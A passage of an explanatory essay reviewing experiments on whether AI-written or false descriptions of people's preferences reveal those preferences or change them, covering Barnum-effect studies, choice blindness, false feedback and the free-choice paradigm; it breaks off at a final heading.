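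Of the 39 students, 34 rated the sketch four or five out of five for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a two, but still gave the questionnaire it was supposedly based on a four. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar in their sketch, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

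One of the statements, "You prefer a certain amount of change and variety", was about a preference, and 37 of the students said it was true. Listeners would probably be just as likely to say that a music profile was true if it said they enjoy old favorites but are open to new sounds.

Forer did not think such statements were false. Nearly everyone is self-critical at times, but people differ in how much. A universal statement leaves out the degree, so it can be true of a person without distinguishing them from anyone else. "You prefer jazz" is more specific, but it also leaves out how strong the preference is.

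*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the experiments that followed. People usually rated a general sketch as more accurate if the researcher said it was written specifically for them, and an AI-written profile is always presented that way. They also accepted favorable sketches more readily than unfavorable ones.

The evidence that authority matters is weaker. Forer thought people were more likely to accept a description in a prestigious setting, and many users may see an AI with access to all their data as an authority. But when experimenters varied the test that a sketch supposedly came from, the ratings usually changed little. In one comparison, students rated a sketch almost as highly when it was attributed to a joke test as when it was attributed to a real one.

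Dickson and Kelly object to the idea that people in these studies are simply gullible. People accept many of the statements because they do fit, and because there is nothing to compare them with. People can often tell true feedback from false when it is specific, and they can spot a generic description if asked how individual it is. In a 1984 study by Harris and Greene, people rated general feedback as more accurate than their real results from a personality test, but also as less individual. A service that asks users only "Is this accurate?" may therefore end up producing vaguer profiles. Dickson and Kelly describe the same risk for psychologists, whose clients may praise them more for general statements than for specific ones.

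People differ in how readily they believe claims about themselves, whatever the source. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that people who found astrology and personality-based predictions more believable also found AI predictions about personal behavior more believable. A longer account, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), reports that the link held after adjusting for traits including gullibility, belief in the paranormal and trust in AI. Some people may give high ratings to almost any description of themselves, so a high rating reflects the reader as well as the profile. This doesn't mean that AI profiles are no better than horoscopes.

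### What a stranger's profile reveals

Researchers can separate these influences by asking people to rate strangers' profiles as well as their own, as Sguerra and colleagues did. The same system writes both kinds of profile, so they should be about equally vague, flattering and well written. If people don't know which is which, both also seem equally authoritative. The main remaining difference is whose data the system used.

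Suppose the jazz listener rates their own profile six out of seven. If they would also give a stranger's profile a six, their rating shows only that the system writes agreeable descriptions. If they would give the stranger's profile a two, their own profile probably contains something specific to them. Sguerra and colleagues made this comparison by subtracting each person's median rating of strangers' profiles from their rating of their own, which also corrects for people who rate every profile generously.

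In a similar comparison in the values study, an AI answered personal questions as if it were the participant, and participants rated each answer from one to six for how much it was like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers meant to express the opposite of their values averaged 2.27. Answers based on randomly chosen values averaged 3.70, and some participants explained that these were nice or general enough to suit anyone. The 4.83 is therefore weaker evidence of personal insight than it would seem without the random answers.

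The Deezer comparison has three limitations. Twelve of the 17 profiles described the same person, so participants could have identified their own from the recurring artists and genres. Employees of a music company may also know their own taste unusually well. Finally, comparison with a stranger's profile tests only whether a description is specific, not whether it leaves anything out, such as the missing reggae.

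Even a profile that passes this test may change the person who reads it. The participant in the values study agreed with the AI about national security only after reading its explanation. If he had rated the AI's accuracy then, his changed opinion would have raised the rating. Researchers who want to know whether a profile was accurate before people read it need to ask them about themselves first.

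People must also recognize themselves in a description to adopt it as part of their identity, as the advertising experiments suggested. So when a listener thinks "yes, that's me", they may have learned nothing new from the profile, or they may have begun to adopt it.

### Discovering a preference or creating one

A listener who says "I never realized how much I love jazz" may have discovered an existing preference or acquired a new one by reading the profile. They may not be able to tell which. Suppose they thought jazz made up 40% of their choices when it really made up 60%. These invented figures show what could happen after they read "You prefer jazz":

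| Effect of the profile | Share of jazz they report | Share of jazz they pick |
|---|---|---|
| It corrects their report | 60% | 60% |
| It pulls their answer too far | 75% | 60% |
| It changes their preference | 75% | 75% |

A profile that corrects someone brings their report closer to what they already do, while a profile that creates a preference changes their behavior to match the description more closely. In the last row, the listener's report is perfectly accurate, so a researcher who saw only the final figures would conclude that the listener knew themselves well. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs to know what the listener picked before reading the profile.

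A change in what people play can still be mistaken for a change in what they like. The Deezer employee already loved carioca funk, so if someone helped them find good tracks, they would play more of it without liking it any more than before. The same could happen to a listener whose profile reminds them of a style they had stopped looking for.

Evidence from before the profile would therefore help, provided the system did not use it to write the profile. A listener who already had a shelf of jazz records and old concert tickets did not get their love of jazz from an app. Such belongings are better evidence than the listener's memories, which the profile may have made selective, or the streaming log, which partly reflects the service's own selections.

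If a listener would have accepted a different description, such as "You prefer folk", just as readily, their feeling of recognition is poor evidence that they already had the preference in their profile. Nobody can read both profiles for the first time, so researchers have to compare people who receive different versions at random.

When a taste is still forming, there may be little to discover, and old records and tickets would not help identify a taste that is only a month old. Yun and colleagues warn that a system could turn a passing state, such as stress before an exam, into a lasting description that people then use to understand themselves.

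## What experiments with AI feedback have found

To test the five views directly, researchers would give people an AI-written profile with one statement altered at random, then record what those people chose. No such experiment seems to have been published yet. Yun and colleagues came close when they showed people a language model's account of their own values, but they asked what people thought of the account and did not record later choices. Other researchers recorded choices but gave people much less to read, such as one sentence about what they cared about or a notice that an AI had predicted their next move.

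These experiments suggest that AI feedback can change what people choose and how they describe themselves. The results are least certain on whether feedback about a person's values changes their choices, which is the question that matters most for profiles.

### A random sentence about who should get a kidney

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told people what an AI had supposedly concluded about their moral values. There was no AI, and the researchers picked each person's statement at random. The experiments are useful here because people who read different statements should have had the same values on average beforehand.

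Participants recruited online in the United States decided which of two patients should get a donor kidney. Both patients were 40. One was expected to live longer after the transplant, while the other had more children to support. The researchers recorded how often each participant picked the patient with the longer life expectancy.

In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices and then read that, according to an AI model, they cared "a lot" about either life expectancy or the number of dependents. They then made the same ten choices again in a different order. Neither statement had a detectable effect, and the two sets of choices were almost identical.

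Chan and colleagues suggest that people had already settled on a rule during the first ten choices. This would have been easy, because one patient always had 20 years to live and no dependents, and the other always had four dependents. Participants only had to decide how many years the second patient needed to have left to be chosen. The statement's wording was also weak, because someone can care a lot about both life expectancy and dependents, so it did not imply that either should take priority.

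In the second experiment, with 322 people, the statement now came before any of the kidney choices, and people were told that they cared more about one of the two features than about the other. To make the assessment believable, the researchers first asked people how much other features, such as race, should matter. Some participants also had to say whether they agreed with the assessment before they went on to 20 pairs of patients.

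| What people read | Choices for the longer life expectancy | p-value against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment (control group) | 45% | |
| "You care more about life expectancy" | 56% | 0.056 |
| The same, then a question about whether they agreed | 56% | 0.057 |
| "You care more about dependents" | 40% | 0.307 |
| The same, then a question about whether they agreed | 49% | 0.85 |

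The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the statement had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The result for the life-expectancy statement came close to that threshold, but Chan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, as Kraut did with the charity labels. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.11. The statement about dependents had no clear effect, and the group that also answered the question moved slightly in the direction opposite to the one predicted.

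One possible reason is that the average participant already leaned towards dependents. People in the control group chose the patient with more dependents 55% of the time, so many readers who were told "you care more about dependents" already knew it. The life-expectancy statement went against the average person's leaning, so it had more room to change preferences.

The most relevant comparison for profiles is between people who read opposite statements, since all of them had just read something about themselves. Those groups differed by 16 percentage points when they weren't asked about agreement and by 7 points when they were. Chan and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences.

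They did look at whether people agreed with what they read:

| Statement | Choices for the longer life expectancy, among those who agreed | Among those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| "You care more about life expectancy" | 69% (49 people) | 19% (18 people) |
| "You care more about dependents" | 34% (46 people) | 81% (21 people) |

Only the choice of which statement people read was random, so those who agreed with it may already have differed from those who disagreed. Someone who already cared most about life expectancy would accept the first statement, reject the second, and choose the patient with longer to live after reading either one. The split is therefore not strong evidence that people follow a description they accept and defy one they reject, and Chan and colleagues also advise against drawing strong conclusions from it.

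About 73% of participants accepted the statement about life expectancy, and 69% accepted the opposite one. Because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other, these figures imply that at least roughly 40% would have agreed with either. This is a problem for any service that treats "yes, that's me" as proof that a profile is accurate.

The published figures are too inconsistent to show how large the effects were compared with the ordinary differences between people, so any standardized effect size calculated from them would be unreliable. In the second experiment, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary, is 10 to 13 points for the whole groups but 23 to 30 points for the subgroups who agreed or disagreed. These figures can't both be right, because combining a subgroup that averages 69% with one that averages 19% should give a standard deviation of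 about 36 points. And if people varied by only 10 to 13 points, a difference of 11 points between groups of this size would have been clearly statistically significant, not borderline. The subgroups for the life-expectancy statement also add up to 67 people, although the paper puts 60 in that group.

### Giving up a sure dollar

The game with two boxes that Naito and Shirado used adapts Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory. Its payoffs depend on the player's choice and on what the AI had supposedly predicted:

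| Player's choice | AI predicted "only box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In the largest of the four studies, with 601 people, about 43% gave up the extra dollar they would have received for taking both boxes when the researchers said an AI had filled box B, although no AI had actually made a prediction. When a random generator had filled the box, 15.3% gave up the dollar.

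Across this study and an earlier one with 200 people, the AI multiplied the odds of taking only box B by 3.39, with a margin of error from 2.45 to 4.70. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't, so the share who gave up the dollar grew by a smaller factor. In the larger study, about 2.8 times as many people gave it up.

Some players may have treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, a player who reasons this way expects 3q dollars from box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from both. Box B alone is the better choice only if q is above two thirds. But players on average thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which gives $1.86 for box B alone and $2.14 for both, so even by this reasoning the average player should have taken both boxes. Players who took only box B thought the AI was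 about as accurate as players who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they tied their final choice to the one they expected to make.

Half of the players in the AI condition of this study first chatted with GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, whether they believed in luck, and how they dealt with regret. After eight exchanges, it described their personality and told them it now knew what they would do, without saying what that was. This may be the closest any experiment has come to showing people a language model's profile of them just before they make a choice.

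The chat made no clear difference to people's choices. Of those who had it, 42% took only box B, compared with 45% of those who were simply told about the AI. The chat also didn't make people think the AI was more accurate. However, the researchers did not vary the description or report whether people described as cautious chose differently from people described as bold, so the descriptions may still have made some players more likely to take only box B and others less likely.

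A few players did consider how the AI had assessed them. One said they were rather risk-averse, assumed the AI had detected this, and tried to do the opposite of what it would predict. This would have cost the player money, because an AI that predicted caution would have left box B empty.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people adopt a description, because the AI's prediction was hidden when players chose, so they could not follow it as they might follow "You prefer jazz". Players also rarely said they had liked one option more than the other. The supposed prediction seems to have changed how they reasoned about the game, but there is no sign that it changed their preferences.

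### Did the prediction make itself come true?

In the five-round study, the AI predicted "only box B" in every round for about half of the players and "both boxes" in every round for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the fifth, even though its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A simpler explanation may be that players were learning from their losses. When the AI always predicted "both boxes", box B was always empty. A player who took only box B won nothing and could see that taking both would have paid a dollar. When the AI always predicted "only box B", that box always held $3, so every player won $3 or $4 and had less reason to change. Learning from losses would therefore lead the first group to change more than the second.

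That is what happened. Among players whose box B was always empty, the share taking only that box fell from about half to 30.6%. Among those whose box B was always full, the share hardly changed. By the fifth round, the AI was right about 69% of the time for players with an empty box and 49% for those with a full one, so the whole rise in accuracy came from the players with an empty box. If only about one in eight of the players who had just won nothing switched after each round, that would be enough to produce the fall.

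Players' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed close to 58% even as the AI became more accurate. This also fits the explanation that players were learning from their losses, since a player can learn that box B is a bad bet without forming any view about who filled it.

Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% who took only box B when a random generator had filled it. But those people were in another study and played only once. The players with the AI started at about 50% and had seen at most four results before their last choice, so they may not have finished learning. The AI study had no comparison group for whom box B was always empty for some unrelated reason. The researchers left out a random generator partly because one that always gave the same result would have required deceiving people.

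A profile could produce a similar illusion. If the film service recommended only science fiction, its profile of the viewer would seem more accurate even if the viewer did not believe it.

### Being told how one feels

Like a profile of someone's preferences, a device that interprets its wearer's emotions describes something the person can also judge from their own experience. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports an experiment in which 64 people saw readings of electrodermal activity, small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. The researchers told some people that the readings showed when they were "alert and engaged", told others that they showed when they were "stressed", and gave the rest no interpretation.

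The wording significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Participants could test whether the system was right, but they still deferred to it, and some set aside their own judgment because they thought it had information about their emotions that they lacked. In an accompanying survey of 188 people, many expected automatic emotion tracking to measure emotions objectively.

This is good evidence that the same kind of data can affect people differently depending on the sentence that accompanies it. A listening log could likewise support either "You prefer jazz" or "You move between jazz and several other styles". The comparison is limited because a racing heart before an interview may be hard to classify as stress or excitement, whereas a listener usually knows whether they are enjoying a song. The experiment also measured how people judged their feelings, so it can't show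 what they would have chosen to do.

*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that smartwatch users trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain of their feelings, though a worse reading than they expected sometimes worried them. Some felt better after seeing a more positive reading, while a few felt that the watch had dismissed their negative emotions. The sample was small, but the result fits Bem's theory that people rely on outward evidence when their inner cues are weak. A devoted jazz fan should be hard to persuade that they prefer folk, though reading that they do might still bother them.

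### Conversation alone can change how people describe themselves

During conversations, ChatGPT users often see what it has inferred about them. Two experiments from 2026 found that a conversation can change how people describe themselves even without a profile, which complicates any test of the profile's own effect.

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 people rate themselves on 20 traits before and after chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half talked about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself 100 times on the same traits.

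After personal conversations, people described themselves more like the chatbot described itself. The total gap across 20 traits, each contributing at most 1, fell from 4.19 to 3.83, an average of less than two points per trait on a slider from 0 to 100. The gap also narrowed by 0.16 after impersonal conversations, but that change was not statistically significant. Shifts were larger after longer conversations. People's self-descriptions also became slightly more alike, since everyone had talked to the same chatbot.

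The chatbot did not tell them what they were like. The researchers searched the 1,919 turns of conversation and found only 13 that mentioned any of the 20 traits. Of the people who discussed personal topics, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

Mood is another possible explanation. Twelve of the 20 traits were positive, and a chatbot probably rates itself highly on those. If a pleasant chat about people's dreams makes them feel better about themselves, their self-ratings would move towards the chatbot's even if they had picked up nothing from its personality. Whichever explanation is right, researchers who showed someone a profile after such a chat could mistake the effect of the chat for the effect of the profile.

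*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found a shift in values using a stronger comparison group. The 200 participants advised people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Before writing their advice on the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about the same considerations. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

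After the conversation, participants gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than those who had only read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and came mostly from values related to personal success and status. All three chatbots moved people in about the same direction. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

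Those who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task, so the extra thinking time may explain part of the shift. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their values changed, so researchers can't assume that participants who found the AI unimpressive were unaffected by it.

Talking to an AI can also make people more willing to talk to one again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for five minutes. Those who got the AI became more willing to choose it in future, even if they had wanted a human. In another study, which followed 981 people for 28 days, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI only when the topics were personal. These shifts in reported preferences did not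 require a description of the person.

An AI can also use what it knows about someone without displaying it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that drew on people's context changed their decisions, and they felt more influenced by it than by an AI that ignored their context. They did not find it more likeable, intelligent or trustworthy. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied repeated conversations about relationships. It compared an AI that personalized its answers, using either memory or a survey, with one that did not. Many of the changes over time appeared in all the groups, but personalization seemed to affect how people received advice and what they shared.

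To measure the effect of reading a profile, researchers would have to vary only the displayed description, keeping the amount of conversation and the chatbot's use of personal information the same for everyone. A before-and-after comparison of ChatGPT users who read their memory summary would not separate the effect of reading it from the effects of conversation and personalization.

### Do people give more weight to a human expert?

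Chan and colleagues' third experiment gave 369 people the same kidney choices and comparative statements. Some read that the assessment came from an AI, and others read that it came from a test by "expert psychologists".

| Supposed source | Told they cared more about life expectancy | Told they cared more about dependents |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 45% | 42% |
| Expert psychologists | 60% | 42% |

In the control group, 40% of choices went to the patient with the longer life expectancy. The psychologists' statement about life expectancy raised that share by 20 percentage points (p < 0.001). The AI's statement raised it by 5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The difference between the two sources was significant (p = 0.01). Neither source moved people towards choosing patients with dependents.

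This is the clearest effect in the three kidney experiments, and the AI did not produce it. But the comparison was not quite fair, because only the psychologists were described as "expert". The researchers also told people that their answers would help either to train an AI or to develop a psychological test, and participants may have been keener to give consistent or respectable answers to psychologists. The analysis left out 59 people who could not correctly report the assessment or its source, so the results describe people who had read the statement attentively. Users who skim a profile may respond less.

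Naito and Shirado found a smaller difference in the same direction when they asked 303 people about three imaginary situations. In one, a phone company has already decided who gets a discount, based on a prediction of who will use little data. The customer then gets an offer of free extra data. Accepting it can't affect the discount, just as taking the extra box can't change what is in box B. Across the three situations, people turned down the free benefit 10.6% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when human experts had.

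The difference between AI and human experts was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but it may not reflect how accurate people thought each one's predictions were. In another situation, an employer has used an AI to predict whether a candidate will interview elsewhere. Some participants said they wouldn't want to work for a company that hired this way, which gave them a good reason to accept the other interview even if they thought the AI was excellent at predicting people's behavior.

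In both comparisons, the human experts had more influence than the AI, so people do not seem to treat AI as a uniquely powerful authority on themselves. This counts against any claim that a description changes people simply because a machine wrote it.

However, a real profile may carry more authority than the AIs in these experiments did. Chan's participants had answered 14 questions about features that did not appear in the later choices, and Naito and Shirado told people nothing about how accurate the AI was. Spotify listeners know that the service has recorded years of their listening. In the emotion experiment, people deferred to the system because they thought it had privileged information about them, and a music service does have a record that its listeners lack. No human expert has that record either, so comparing "an AI" with "a psychologist" may miss the main reason people would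 believe a profile.

### Before or after people have made up their minds

The kidney experiments also suggest that a description matters more if people read it before they start choosing. The statements had no visible effect when they came after ten choices, but one of them may have had an effect when it came first. Chan and colleagues had expected this, and cite research by Amir and Levav that found that tendencies people build up through repeated choices are harder to change than those they pick up from the context.

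The two experiments differed in more than timing. The later one used comparative wording, varied both patients instead of keeping one the same, and asked people questions beforehand to make the assessment more believable. It also had more than three times as many participants, so it could detect smaller effects. Any of these might explain the different results. To isolate timing, researchers would have to show the same statement to some people before the choices and to others halfway through them.

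In the sitcom experiment, it made no significant difference whether people saw the made-up rating before or after the episode. This does not contradict the kidney results, because both groups of viewers still had to work out their own rating when they saw the made-up one. The people who had made ten kidney choices had already worked out their answers and could repeat them.

If timing does matter in this way, a music profile can have little effect on most listeners, because they have already made thousands of choices by the time they read it. In the kidney experiment, ten choices seem to have been enough. A chatbot may describe its users much earlier. For example, ChatGPT may remind someone planning their first trip to Singapore that they dislike cramped seating before they have chosen any restaurants there.

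## Whether the preference moves or only the report, and for how long

The five views differ most on whether reading a profile changes the jazz listener's preference or only the preference they report, and on how long any change lasts.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers mislead people about their own earlier choices or answers. Like a profile, the false information describes people's preferences and seems to come from their own behaviour. Because it is false, people who later act on it have not simply learned something true about themselves.

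### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness means failing to notice that a choice or answer presented as one's own is not the one that was given. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden study it with a trick from card magic. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used the trick on 40 people, most of them students:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces for four seconds. She has hidden a card with the opposite face behind them.
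2. She lays the photographs face down, and the participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. She slides a card across the table. Usually it shows the face they chose, but sometimes it is the hidden card, with the face they rejected.
4. The participant picks up the card and explains why they preferred that face.
5. The participant rates both faces from one to ten.

Each person saw 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Participants then chose again from all the pairs, without any swaps, and finally rated every face separately.

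Participants noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting people who said at the end that something had seemed odd. Some people in these experiments justify the swapped choice with details that only the rejected face has. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) gives the example of someone who says they liked a woman's earrings when the woman they chose wore none.

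The swaps also affected later choices. People chose the same face again 93% of the time without a swap, but only 57% after one. In the separate ratings at the end, they rated the face they had originally chosen higher than the rejected one by 1.2 points when there had been no swap and by 0.2 points after a swap.

Participants might have come to like the rejected face because they looked at it for longer. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment without ratings. After a swap, 20 people repeated their original choice 62% of the time. Another 20 held the picture of the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had not chosen it, and repeated their choice 78% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant.

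People repeated their original choice 44% of the time when they failed to notice a swap and 83% of the time when they noticed. But people who strongly preferred one face may be more likely both to notice a swap and to choose that face again. The overall rate of 57% is fairer because it includes every swap, noticed or not.

Choices changed as well as ratings, which is evidence that a description affects more than people's ratings. However, the faces belonged to strangers, nothing depended on the choice, and everything took place in one session. Someone who says twice which of two photographs they prefer may only be giving the researcher consistent answers.

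### A false summary of a voter's opinions

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, came closer to testing a profile by showing people a false summary of many answers. In the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election, they asked 160 people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as whether to raise petrol tax.

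For 113 of these people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. Participants then explained some of the altered answers. Finally, the experimenter added up the answers in front of them to show which coalition the sheet favoured. The other 47 people went through the same steps with their real answers.

People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. As a result, 92% ended up with a summary that contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. On a 100-point scale of voting intention, people with altered answers moved an average of 15.9 points towards the coalition their summary favoured. Ten per cent switched sides, and 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided.

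People who were shown their real answers shifted by only 1.7 points. If profiles work the same way, an accurate one should have little effect on most readers. Around half of the people whom the false summary did not influence said they had ignored it because of their ideological identity or their past votes. A lifelong jazz fan could dismiss a surprising profile for a similar reason.

The researchers revealed the trick immediately afterwards, so they could not test whether the effect lasted. The effect may also depend on the country or the election. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they didn't notice the alteration.

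*Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". The researchers suspect that the wording mattered, because the feedback implied that people were open-minded. Telling people they were "wishy-washy" might have produced a different result.

### Having to explain a false answer

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested people again after a week. They ran the same experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 people. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four marks to the opposite side of the scale.

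The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to read out where each mark was, and the other half to explain their position as well. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They were more likely to correct an altered answer if they had been confident in their original one. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

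The researchers' combined estimates for the two experiments imply these average shifts towards the false answer, in points out of 100:

| Altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no explanation required | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted, explanation required | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected, no explanation required | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, explanation required | 3.9 | 1.7 |

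After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer. For answers the software had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people's views change more when they have to argue for the false answer. This fits Bem's theory, since people who hear themselves defend a position may infer that they hold it. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the false ones, 53% compared with 44% in the first experiment and 56% compared with 46% in the second. The false answers they still accepted may therefore have concerned issues on which their views were weaker to begin with, which could also explain the larger change.

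Comparing all the altered answers, whether or not people corrected them, avoids this problem. By that measure, explaining added only about three points to the shift in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. People who spent longer explaining a false answer they had accepted did not shift further either. But people's initial confidence did not predict how far they moved, so weaker views are less likely to explain the larger shifts. Explaining may help some people notice the error and make others more committed to it, so its overall effect is uncertain.

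The altered marks may also have acted as anchors, which could account for all of the immediate effect. The average participant's original mark was about 25 points from the middle of the scale, and the false one was about as far on the other side. With a pull of 0.35, as in the joke experiment, that 50-point gap would shift an answer by 17.5 points. The actual shift across all altered answers, compared with unaltered ones, was only about 12 or 13 points.

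A week later, the same comparison gives a shift of about five points in the first experiment and seven in the second. Anchoring explains this less easily, though people may have remembered and repeated the answers they gave a few minutes after the trick. Nobody recorded whether they acted on their new opinions.

### False feedback about gambles

*How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2022) measured choices instead of opinions. The researchers gave 240 people in an online panel 63 choices between a gamble and a sure amount, such as a 1% chance of winning £400 versus a certain £5.20. Half the participants chose between possible gains and half between possible losses.

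Participants then saw all 63 choices again, with their earlier picks highlighted, and confirmed them by choosing again. For half of them, the software highlighted the option they had rejected each time. Finally, everyone made the same choices a third time, without highlighting. These are the results for the last round, on a scale from 0 (always risk-seeking) to 1 (always risk-averse):

| Type of choice | After correct feedback | After false feedback |
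|---|---|---|
| Gains | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Losses | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction of the false feedback. The feedback seems to have worked by changing people's choices while they could see it, because those choices predicted their choices in the last round.

But participants may also have been confused. They usually avoided risk with gains and took risks with losses, so false feedback pushed both groups towards the middle of the scale. If the wrong highlights led people to choose more haphazardly, that would have had the same effect. No money depended on the choices, so participants had little reason to work out what they wanted. The experiment also took only about 17 minutes, so it could not show whether any change lasted.

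### How noisy ratings can look like a change of preference

Psychologists have studied whether choosing changes preferences since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about the same, and rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Researchers call the sum of these two changes "spread", and for decades they took it as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked.

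Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, proved that spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change, as long as choices partly reflect what people like and ratings measure it imperfectly.

Suppose a group of listeners rate a jazz album and a folk album, and all give both a seven. Half of them actually prefer the jazz album, by 7.5 to 6.5, and the other half prefer the folk album by the same margin, but the first ratings are too noisy to show this. Each listener then chooses an album to keep, and 80% choose the one they like more. When they rate the albums again, the new ratings on average match how they really feel.

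| Listener's choice | Share of listeners | Change for chosen album | Change for rejected album | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The album they like more | 80% | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| The album they like less | 20% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The average spread is 0.6 points, although nobody's liking for either album has changed. The choice only helped reveal which album each listener already preferred. The spread would be the same if they had chosen after the second rating, when the choice could not have affected the ratings.

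Chen and Risen used this reversed order as a control. They had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The spread was 2.20 places for people who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for people who chose after it, which was not a significant difference. They then tested another 100 people, who knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). Choosing may have had some effect, but much of the apparent change also occurred when people chose after both rankings.

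A profile could create the same illusion. Suppose the service writes "You prefer jazz" for everyone who chose the jazz album and "You prefer folk" for everyone else. Listeners' ratings of the album in the style their profile names would rise by 0.3 points on average, even if nobody read the profile. The apparent change would be larger if the profiles were more accurate, reaching 0.5 points if the service identified everyone's favourite correctly.

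### Does choosing still matter without the artefact?

Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide at random which choices to swap, so a swapped card contains no information about which face the person really prefers.

*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) avoided it by having people choose without seeing the options. 21 people rated how happy they would be to spend a holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then told them that the names of two places would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one. In fact, only meaningless symbols appeared. Afterwards, the screen showed two places, with a star above the one the person had supposedly chosen.

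People later rated the "chosen" places slightly higher than before, while their ratings of the "rejected" places did not change. When a computer openly made the choice for them, neither rating changed. The researchers checked this with two further groups, of 19 and 20 people. Apparently, people had to believe the choice was their own for their ratings to change.

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a 2013 review by Izuma and Murayama, found a fairly small average effect of 0.26 standard deviations in four studies that dealt with the artefact. Another study with a proper control, *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010), found that choosing changed both people's ratings and activity in their striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward. This suggests that more than the wording of an answer changed, though brain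 activity does not show what someone will choose next.

The effect disappeared in a test with real money. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) analysed the choices of 586 people under a plan published in advance. One lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Some people first chose between this lottery and an obviously worse one, for example with a top prize 20 pence lower. Others chose between it and an obviously better one. By assigning these pairs at random, the researchers could control whether people took or rejected the original lottery without deceiving them.

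Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Across eight such choices, people who had earlier taken the original lotteries chose them 6.05 times on average, and people who had earlier rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

This is strong evidence that choosing something does not by itself make people want it more, at least with lotteries. It is weaker evidence about profiles, because someone who takes £4.70 over £4.50 at the same odds learns nothing about their own taste, whereas a profile describes its reader's choices as revealing a preference.

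### How long the effects last

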